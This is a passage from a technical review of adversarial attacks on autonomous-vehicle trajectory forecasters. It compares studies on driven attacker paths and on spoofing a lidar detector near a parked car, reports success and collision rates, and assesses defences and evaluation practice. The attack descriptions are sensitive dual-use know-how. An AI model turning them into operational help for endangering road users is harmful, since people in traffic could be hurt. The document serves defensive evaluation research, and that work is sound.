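The victim car's measurements add another error. Even the best localisation methods of 2021 were off by more than 20 cm per frame on average, and S-ATTack bases its limit for pedestrians on this figure. An error of 20 cm is almost four times the average shift in Schumann and colleagues' attack, but it does not necessarily hide the attack, because the twelve shifts in a history all push the forecast the same way, while random errors partly cancel.

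The size of the whole perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. For twelve positions with an average shift of 5.4 cm, it is at least

0.054 · √12 ≈ 0.19 m

If each position has an independent error that averages 20 cm, the noise in the attack's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.16 m. The attack and the noise together would typically push the forecast by between 0.03 and 0.35 m, so the same drive might have almost no effect one time and nearly double the effect another time. In about one history in eight, the noise alone would push the forecast as far as the attack does. With an average error of 5 cm, the standard deviation drops to 0.04 m and the attack would usually still work.

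This calculation assumes that the forecast responds in proportion to the perturbation and that errors in successive frames are independent. An evaluator can avoid both assumptions by adding recorded tracker errors to the altered histories. If adding these errors to unaltered histories often causes the same failure, the forecaster is unreliable even without an attacker.

### The victim car's timing and speed

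An attack also depends on when the victim car samples the attacker's position. Suppose the computed path alternates between 20 cm to the left and 20 cm to the right at successive samples, half a second apart. If the victim car samples a quarter of a second later than planned, it records the attacker's car near the middle each time, and the perturbation almost disappears. At ten samples per second, the timing can be off by at most 0.05 seconds, so a smooth perturbation changes much less.

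Lou and colleagues also object that existing attacks assume a particular speed for the victim car. In a driven attack, the attacker's positions on the road do not depend on that speed, so it mainly affects the consequences. If the victim car drives 3 m/s slower than expected, it will be 9 m further back after three seconds, and a falsely predicted lane change ahead of it may require only gentle braking.

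An evaluator can test these assumptions without using a road. After computing an attack, the evaluator replays it a few hundred times, each time with new control errors, detection errors, sampling times and victim speeds, and reports how often the forecast still fails. A capable attacker would prepare for such variation, so the optimiser should too. Instead of maximising the error for one exact path, it can maximise the average error over random variations:

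maximise over δ: mean of E(X + δ + e), averaged over random errors e

E is the forecast error, X is the original history and δ is the perturbation. Lou and colleagues use this approach, called expectation over transformation, to make their own attack work at several victim speeds.

### The risk to the attacker

In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues argue that attackers may not want to drive an adversarial trajectory because it could endanger them. They propose tampering with the forecaster's map instead.

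The danger depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who drives in the next lane to make the victim car brake mostly endangers the traffic behind the victim. The false-negative collision attack by Schumann and colleagues requires the attacker's car to crash into the victim car. The attacker could avoid injury by controlling the car remotely, but the car would still be damaged and left behind as evidence.

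Song and colleagues address this concern by adding safety rules for the attacker's car to the search. The car must obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance and avoid collisions. It can use at most 60% of full throttle, braking or steering. Under these rules, 341 of 7,000 simulated tests (4.9%) led to a violation by the victim car, and 73.3% of those violations ended in a collision with another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an object.

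The rules excluded many attacks. With the rules in force, attacks succeeded in 8.0% and 8.4% of tests on two driving tasks. When Song and colleagues dropped the rules for those tasks, they found 24 and 27 crashes between the attacker's car and the victim car, apparently in 100 tests each. An attacker who wants to stay safe therefore has fewer options, but still has some.

### Tests with real vehicles

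Zhang and colleagues reproduced a fake lane change against Apollo 6.0, whose forecaster used two seconds of history at ten samples per second, and the simulated Apollo car braked. This shows that an attack on the forecaster can change how a complete driving system behaves, but it is a single demonstration with no success rate, and the attacker's car was also simulated.

In 2025, Bai and colleagues tested attacks on a platform that combines a real vehicle with simulated traffic. The real vehicle ran Autoware with the TNT forecaster, and the attacking cars were simulated. On a straight road, the forecast resembled a U-turn and the vehicle made an emergency stop. On a curve, the vehicle broke a traffic rule and became stuck. At a crossroads, it misjudged the surrounding vehicles, and at a T-junction, false lane-change predictions reduced the area in which it could safely drive.

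Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack transfers to the real world. It supports that claim for the victim car's software, but no physical car had to drive the altered path and no sensor had to measure it. They also don't report how many trials they ran or the success rate for the four scenes.

Their separate evidence of physical realism is weak too. They compared one altered path with 1,000 recorded ones using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the timing of two paths before measuring how much they differ. Only one recorded path fell into the closest category. Even a close match would not show that a car could manage the required accelerations, because the method discounts differences in timing.

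| Study | Attacker's car | Victim car |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | simulated | simulated, running Apollo |
| Song and colleagues | simulated | simulated, running openpilot or Autoware |
| Bai and colleagues | simulated | real vehicle linked to a simulation |
| Lou and colleagues | real but parked | real, with forecasts computed from its recordings |

None of these tests had a real car drive an attacker's computed path past a real self-driving car. *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025) also demonstrated adversarial manoeuvres in simulation and left controlled tests on real vehicles to future work. The Acero paper cites footage of a Tesla on Autopilot that steered off the road as another vehicle passed on its left, forcing the driver to intervene. Ordinary driving can evidently cause such failures, but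 one incident does not show that an attacker could produce them on demand.

### Deceiving the sensors instead

The attack by Lou and colleagues requires no precise driving because the attacker's car stays parked. Objects near the parked car distort what the victim car's laser scanner detects, so the tracking software records movement that never happened. The forecaster may then predict from this false history that the parked car will pull out.

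No car has to drive the false history, so limits on acceleration and steering no longer determine what is possible. Suppose a detector records a parked car's position ten times per second, and the latest position is 1 m to the side of the earlier ones. The computed acceleration is 100 m/s². No car can accelerate sideways that fast, but a detector can make this error, and a test that applied vehicle limits would wrongly exclude it.

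The false history has to match the detector's errors instead. Lou and colleagues measured these errors in 100 nuScenes scenes and one scene of their own. Detected positions were mostly within 1 m of the correct ones along each axis, while the headings fell into separate groups, including one in which the car seemed to face backwards. A single range covering all the headings would also allow headings that the detector rarely or never produces. The attack therefore handles each group separately, keeps each value within two standard deviations of the group's mean and penalises distance from the nearest observed error.

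| | Attacker drives the path | Attacker deceives the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the car's motion | the victim car's measurement of it |
| Limits on the history | acceleration, steering and grip | errors that the detector can make |
| Future to score against | one that the car can drive after the altered past | the car's actual future, which the attack leaves unchanged |
| Use of a vehicle model | to test feasibility | to detect the attack |

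Scoring is therefore simpler than for a driven attack. The parked car stays parked, so any forecast that it will move is wrong.

Lou and colleagues altered only the latest observation of the parked car and reduced the average distance between Trajectron++'s forecast for it and the victim car's planned path from 6.3 to 2.7 m. Their full attack produced forecasts that collided with the planned path in up to 63% of cases across the nuScenes scenes.

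They also drove a real test car past a parked one at 5 and 10 km/h, then ran the driving software on the recordings, so the car did not react on the road. In 18 of 20 trials, the planned path changed by more than 1 m on average. The speeds were far below those of normal traffic. When the car drove slightly to the left or right of the expected line, only five of ten trials succeeded. Uncertainty about the victim car may therefore be a bigger problem here than for a driven attack, because the detection errors depend on where the victim car is when it scans the parked one.

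Yu and colleagues extend the deception to several successive observations, so that it lasts longer and is harder to filter out. They match the false positions and headings, and the shape of the whole sequence, to the detector's output. On nuScenes, the attack lost less than 25% of its effect under varied conditions.

Vehicle dynamics can still help the defender. Lou and colleagues compared each change of heading with the largest one that a car could make:

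Δθ_max = v · Δt · tan(δ_max) / L

The largest possible change in heading between samples is the steering limit on curvature given earlier, multiplied by the distance travelled between them. Flagging every scene with at least two changes above this limit caught 178 of 400 attacks (44.5%). Replacing the flagged states with ones predicted by a bicycle model reduced the collision rate from 40% to 25%.

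Their limit was lenient. A steering angle of 57° and a wheelbase of 2.5 m allow a curvature of 0.62 per metre, more than twice the maximum for an ordinary car. A tighter limit might catch more attacks, but it might also flag more ordinary detection errors, so an evaluator should measure the false-alarm rate on unaltered scenes before relying on the check.

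## Measuring how far loose limits overstate vulnerability

Two studies have tested attacks on a forecaster on the same data under both loose and strict limits, and their results seem to contradict each other. In Schumann and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the attacks with loose limits caused by far the largest errors. In the 2022 AdvDO experiments, an attack that stayed within its limits caused the largest errors.

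### The 2025 comparison at a simulated junction

Schumann and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ in 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator. The forecaster received twelve positions, a tenth of a second apart, and predicted the next twelve, so the forecast reached only 1.2 seconds ahead. Every attack ran for 100 rounds and could move a position by at most 0.9 m. These are the averages when the attacks targeted the ADE:

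| Attack | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Largest shift (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Added ADE per metre of largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.283 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Shifted positions | 4.045 | about 7.3 | 0.770 | 53.4 | 5.1 |
| Search attack | 3.073 | 5.521 | 0.714 | 49.4 | 4.1 |
| Control inputs | 1.030 | 1.604 | 0.841 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Control inputs, future also constrained | 0.250 | 0.470 | 0.150 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

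The FDE of 7.3 m is an estimate based on the study's other attacks on positions, where the FDE is about 1.8 times the ADE. The study's table lists 3.447 m, but this is probably a copying error, because the same number appears as the ADE in the next row.

Both attacks on positions needed average accelerations above 30 m/s² regardless of their objective, so no car could have driven those histories. Shifting positions produced 3.9 times the ADE of perturbing control inputs, and 16 times the ADE of perturbing control inputs with a constrained future. Counting only the error added by the attack, the factors are 4.3 and 29.

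The larger factors are partly due to a weak attack. Under the same limits and with the future constrained, an attack targeting the FDE raised the ADE to 0.581 m, more than twice what the attack on the ADE itself achieved. The optimiser had therefore failed to find much stronger perturbations, and the logarithmic barrier described earlier is a likely cause. With 0.581 m as the feasible result, the added error falls by a factor of about 8 instead of 29. Even 8 may be too high, because 0.581 m has not been shown to be the maximum.

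The last column of the table also shows that, under the attacks on control inputs, the ADE grew by roughly as much as the car had moved. If a car stays 0.84 m ahead of its recorded position, even a perfect forecast of its motion has an ADE of 0.84 m against the recorded future. Much of the 1.030 m could therefore come from scoring against the recorded future rather than from worse forecasts, though this is an inference from averages.

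The attacks on positions added 4 to 5 m of error per metre of shift. Moving only the last position forward by 1 m raises the computed speed by 10 m/s, which would give a constant-velocity forecast an ADE of 7.5 m. The false speed may therefore have affected Trajectron++ less than it would affect a constant-velocity forecast, so the added error doesn't show a weakness peculiar to Trajectron++.

If Hagenus's thesis is right that nearly all the cars were waiting, the comparison also says little about moving traffic.

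### AdvDO's comparison on nuScenes

In 2022, Cao and colleagues attacked AgentFormer and Trajectron++ in the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, with 30 optimisation steps for every attack. They ran the search attack twice, first with its original limits and then with corrected ones, which used vehicle limits from *AdvSim* and included curvature. The table gives the ADE in metres. The percentage in brackets is the share of paths that broke the curvature limit, and no other attack broke it:

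| Forecaster | No attack | Search, original limits | Search, corrected limits | AdvDO, present state fixed (Opt-end) | AdvDO, first state fixed (Opt-init) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 (10%) | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 (9%) | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 (12%) | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 (14%) | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

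For AgentFormer with a map, the original search attack, which had loose limits, either overstated or understated the vulnerability, depending on which attack it is compared with. On the same scenes, the original search added 0.51 m of error and the corrected one added 0.05 m, which implies a tenfold overstatement. Opt-init added 1.56 m without breaking the curvature limit, so compared with that attack, the original search understated the vulnerability threefold.

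The search attack is probably weak under the corrected limits because of its shared scaling factor. It added only 0.05 m to the error although it could change the car's present state, while Opt-end, which leaves that state unchanged, added 0.40 m. A low error under strict limits can therefore mean either that the forecaster is robust or that the optimiser is poor.

The new limits probably caused the drop from 2.34 to 1.88 m both by ruling out impossible paths and by weakening attacks that had already respected the curvature limit. If ruling out impossible paths explained the whole drop, the 90% of paths that respected the curvature limit would have averaged 1.88 m and the rest about 6.5 m, nearly twice the average under Opt-init. Cao and colleagues could have separated the two effects by averaging the original results without the violating paths.

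The violation rates are uncertain. Cao and colleagues report rates of 9 to 14%, but a second table gives 11 to 19% for the same attacks and forecasters. If each scene contributes one path, a rate of 10% corresponds to only 15 paths, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

That second table weights each forecast error by how strongly it affects the self-driving car's plan. Opt-init raised the average weighted error by 40 to 53%, compared with 70 to 85% for the ordinary ADE. Unweighted error can thus overstate an attack's practical effect even when a car could drive the altered path.

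### Why the two studies disagree

The sampling rate and the length of the forecast explain much of the difference. Suppose an attack puts a car 1 m ahead of its recorded position, either by moving only the last recorded position or by adding a steady acceleration throughout the history. The table shows what each change requires and how far a constant-velocity forecast would then miss the recorded future:

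| | nuScenes: 2 samples per second, 6-second forecast | Simulator: 10 samples per second, 1.2-second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration if only the last position moves | 4 m/s² | 100 m/s² |
| ADE if only the last position moves | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Acceleration if the car gains 1 m steadily | 0.9 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |
| ADE if the car gains 1 m steadily | 5.3 m | 2.2 m |

On nuScenes, the abrupt shift is physically possible, and the steady one causes 71% as much error. In the simulator, no car could make the abrupt shift, and the steady one causes only 29% as much error. Banning impossible motion therefore reduces the error an attacker can cause far more in the simulator. This calculation is for a constant-velocity forecast. A learned forecaster will respond differently, but the calculation does predict which setting has the larger reduction.

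The search attack also had very different limits in the two studies. On nuScenes, the limits came from the ordinary traffic that Zhang and colleagues analysed. In the simulator data, collisions widened the limits so much that the attack behaved almost as if it had no physical limits. Its result of 3.073 m therefore shows the effect of taking limits from unsuitable data, and is little guide to how the attack performs on ordinary traffic.

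Scoring against the recorded future may also inflate the error under Opt-init and the first three attacks in the 2025 table, but not under Opt-end. For AgentFormer with a map, Opt-end raised the ADE by 0.40 m, from 1.83 to 2.23 m, about a quarter of the 1.56 m that Opt-init added. The 0.40 m is a cautious estimate of the error that a drivable history can cause while the recorded future stays reachable. The remaining 1.16 m of Opt-init's increase probably combines scoring error with the forecaster's reliance on the latest state, in unknown proportions.

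The average also hides differences between roads. Cao and colleagues found Opt-end more effective than Opt-init in traffic with little curvature, and they suggest that the present position matters less there. An evaluator who tests only Opt-init because of its higher average would miss these cases.

In the 2025 study, constraining the future reduced the ADE from 1.030 to 0.250 m, but it also reduced the largest shift from 0.841 to 0.150 m. The constraint weakened the attack as well as making the scoring fairer, so the drop in ADE does not isolate scoring error either.

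A better experiment would change one thing at a time. The evaluator could run the attack on control inputs with and without its acceleration and curvature limits, keeping the optimiser and displacement cap the same. Running a second optimiser under the strict limits would show how much damage the first one missed. Scoring every result against both the recorded and the altered future would measure the scoring error directly.

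### Training on feasible and infeasible attacks

Unrealistic attacks could also do harm when developers use them for adversarial training, in which a forecaster learns from attacked histories so that it resists them later. Cao and colleagues trained one version of AgentFormer on the search attack with its original limits and another on Opt-init. They then tested both on normal histories and under both attacks:

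| ADE (m) | Ordinary training | Trained on search attack | Trained on Opt-init |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.83 | 2.69 | 2.38 |
| Search attack | 2.34 | 2.72 | 2.42 |
| Opt-init | 3.39 | 2.81 | 2.54 |

Training on the feasible attack gave lower error than training on the search attack in all three tests, even when the forecaster was tested against the search attack itself. Training on the search attack raised the forecaster's ADE against that attack from 2.34 to 2.72 m.

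Cao and colleagues suggest that unrealistic trajectories caused the difference. This is plausible because a forecaster trained on impossible motion has to learn responses it will never need. But the two attacks differ in strength as well as feasibility, and the study used only one forecaster. A fairer comparison would train on feasible attacks that are as strong as the search attack.

Cao and colleagues report that training on Opt-init improved robustness by 54%. This figure matches the drop in how far the error under attack exceeded the original clean error of 1.83 m, from 1.56 m (3.39 − 1.83) to 0.71 m (2.54 − 1.83). The error under attack itself fell by only 25%, and the clean error rose by 30%, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare.

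Ranking the versions by how much an attack adds to their clean error would reverse the order. Opt-init added 0.12 m to the error of the version trained on the search attack and 0.16 m to the error of the version trained on Opt-init. By this measure, the first version appears slightly more robust, although its forecasts were worse in every test.

### Feasible attacks in the 2026 study of randomised smoothing

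Randomised smoothing runs the forecaster on several noisy copies of a history and averages the results. To test it, Schumann and colleagues used their attack on control inputs with a constrained future, at three caps on displacement. These are the ADEs in metres without smoothing:

| Forecaster and location | No attack | Cap of 0.25 m | Cap of 0.5 m | Cap of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, simulated junction | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
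| ADAPT, simulated junction | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

The result for Trajectron++ on the roundabouts is strong evidence that realistic attacks are not always weak. Even with a cap of 25 cm and limits on acceleration and curvature, the error grew 43-fold. Simple extrapolation probably doesn't explain this. A car that gains 0.25 m over one second by accelerating steadily is 0.5 m/s faster at the end, and a forecast that extends this extra speed for five seconds would be off by only about 1.5 m on average. This comparison is uncertain because the study doesn't report how far ahead the roundabout forecasts reached.

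Results at the simulated junction depend heavily on the set-up. Trajectron++ had a clean ADE of 0.115 m in the 2025 study and 0.473 m in the 2026 study. The constrained attack raised it to 0.250 m in 2025 with a cap of 0.9 m, but to 2.057 m in 2026 with a cap of 1 m. The slightly looser cap can hardly explain an eightfold difference. A longer forecast could explain part of it, but the 2026 study doesn't give the forecast length for this junction either.

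Smoothing appeared to help greatly in some cases. On the roundabouts, training and testing Trajectron++ with a little noise on the control inputs cut its ADE at the 0.25 m cap from 4.989 to 0.487 m. The clean ADE rose from 0.116 to 0.376 m, a larger loss of accuracy than the "marginal reduction" Schumann and colleagues describe.

Some of the smoothed results suggest that the attack was too weak to test the defence properly. With strong noise on the positions, ADAPT's ADE at the junction was 6.576 m without an attack and 5.716 m under the attack with the 1 m cap. An attacker can always leave the history unchanged, so apart from random variation, a competent attack cannot reduce the average error. The researchers may have computed the perturbations for the unsmoothed forecaster, or the noise may have interfered with the optimisation. In either case, an attack that averages its gradients over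 many noisy copies of the history would test the defence more fairly and could show a smaller benefit from smoothing.

### Perturbing inputs without physical limits

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on an Audi Q8 at three crossings. The models predicted the car's own path but did not control the car. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane, and the ten nearest road users. The attack could change each number by up to 0.05, and the altered values did not have to be physically consistent with each other.

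Because the numbers have different units, the same limit has very different effects. A change of 0.05 moves another road user by 5 cm or alters the test car's speed by 0.05 m/s, and neither should matter much. The same change to lane curvature turns a straight road into a bend with a 20 m radius. It can also alter the markers showing whether each of the ten road users exists, which should only be 0 or 1.

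Without an attack, both ADE and FDE stayed below 0.09 m. Under PGD, FDE ranged from 5.3 to 8.0 m. The false lane curvature could account for errors of this size. If the 20 predicted steps cover two seconds, a car following a bend with a 20 m radius at 10 m/s ends up about 9 m to the side of a straight path. The model's predictions would then be reasonable given the false road information. This explanation is an inference, and Mohan and colleagues list attacks on individual groups of inputs as future work.

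The figures therefore show how sensitive the models are if someone can corrupt their inputs directly, as Mohan and colleagues assume, but not what another driver could cause. An evaluator cannot add the missing vehicle limits afterwards, because each input describes a single moment, with no sequence of positions to check.

The experiment does show how much the optimiser matters. With the same limit of 0.05, a single gradient step raised the ADE to between 1.1 and 1.5 m, while ten steps of PGD raised it to between 3.2 and 3.9 m. An evaluator who used only the single-step attack would have missed more than half of the error that PGD produced.

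### Error thresholds chosen in advance

Li and colleagues report that DTP-Attack multiplied the ADE by 1.9 to 4.2. The attack had to reach an ADE of 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape. For Trajectron++ without a map, these thresholds were 2.0 and 3.5 times the ADE without an attack, and the attack raised the ADE to 2.1 and 4.2 times that value. The reported multiples therefore depend largely on the thresholds.

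For the forecaster with a map, the average ADE under attack on nuScenes was 4.05 m, well below the 7.5 m threshold. Either many attacks failed, or Li and colleagues used a lower threshold for that forecaster. Reporting the share of attacks that reached the threshold would make the result easier to interpret.

### A reporting checklist

Several of these uncertainties would disappear if papers reported a few more details. The simplest example is clean error, which differs between papers even for the same model and dataset. For Trajectron++ without a map on nuScenes, Zhang and colleagues report a clean ADE of 5.31 m, Li and colleagues 3.84 m, and Cao and colleagues 2.10 m. The studies may have scored different forecasts or used differently trained versions of the model, so comparing their errors under attack would be misleading.

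How acceleration and jerk are computed also matters. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that computing jerk from centimetre-precision positions sampled ten times per second produces values around 20 m/s³ even for smooth motion. A jerk limit below that would reject ordinary driving unless the evaluator smooths the positions first. The study also recalculates one of its main measures under stricter feasibility requirements, which shows whether a conclusion depends on the chosen limits.

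| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Sampling rate | Samples per second, length of the history and the forecast, any smoothing, and the formulas for acceleration, curvature and jerk |
| Limits | Each limit with its value and unit, whether it applies to the altered value or to the change, and whether it is a hard limit or a penalty |
| Violation rate | The share of altered and unaltered histories that exceed a real car's limits, including limits the attack does not enforce, and the error after removing the violators |
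| Displacement | The average and largest shift, along and across the road, and the shift of the last position |
| Future handling | Which future the forecast is scored against, whether the altered car can reach it, and the error against the altered future if there is one |
| Optimiser strength | Number of steps, restarts and queries, whether more steps still raise the error, and the result of a second optimiser under the same limits |
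| Clean baseline | The error on the same histories without an attack, which of the predicted futures was scored, and the error of a constant-velocity forecast before and after the attack |
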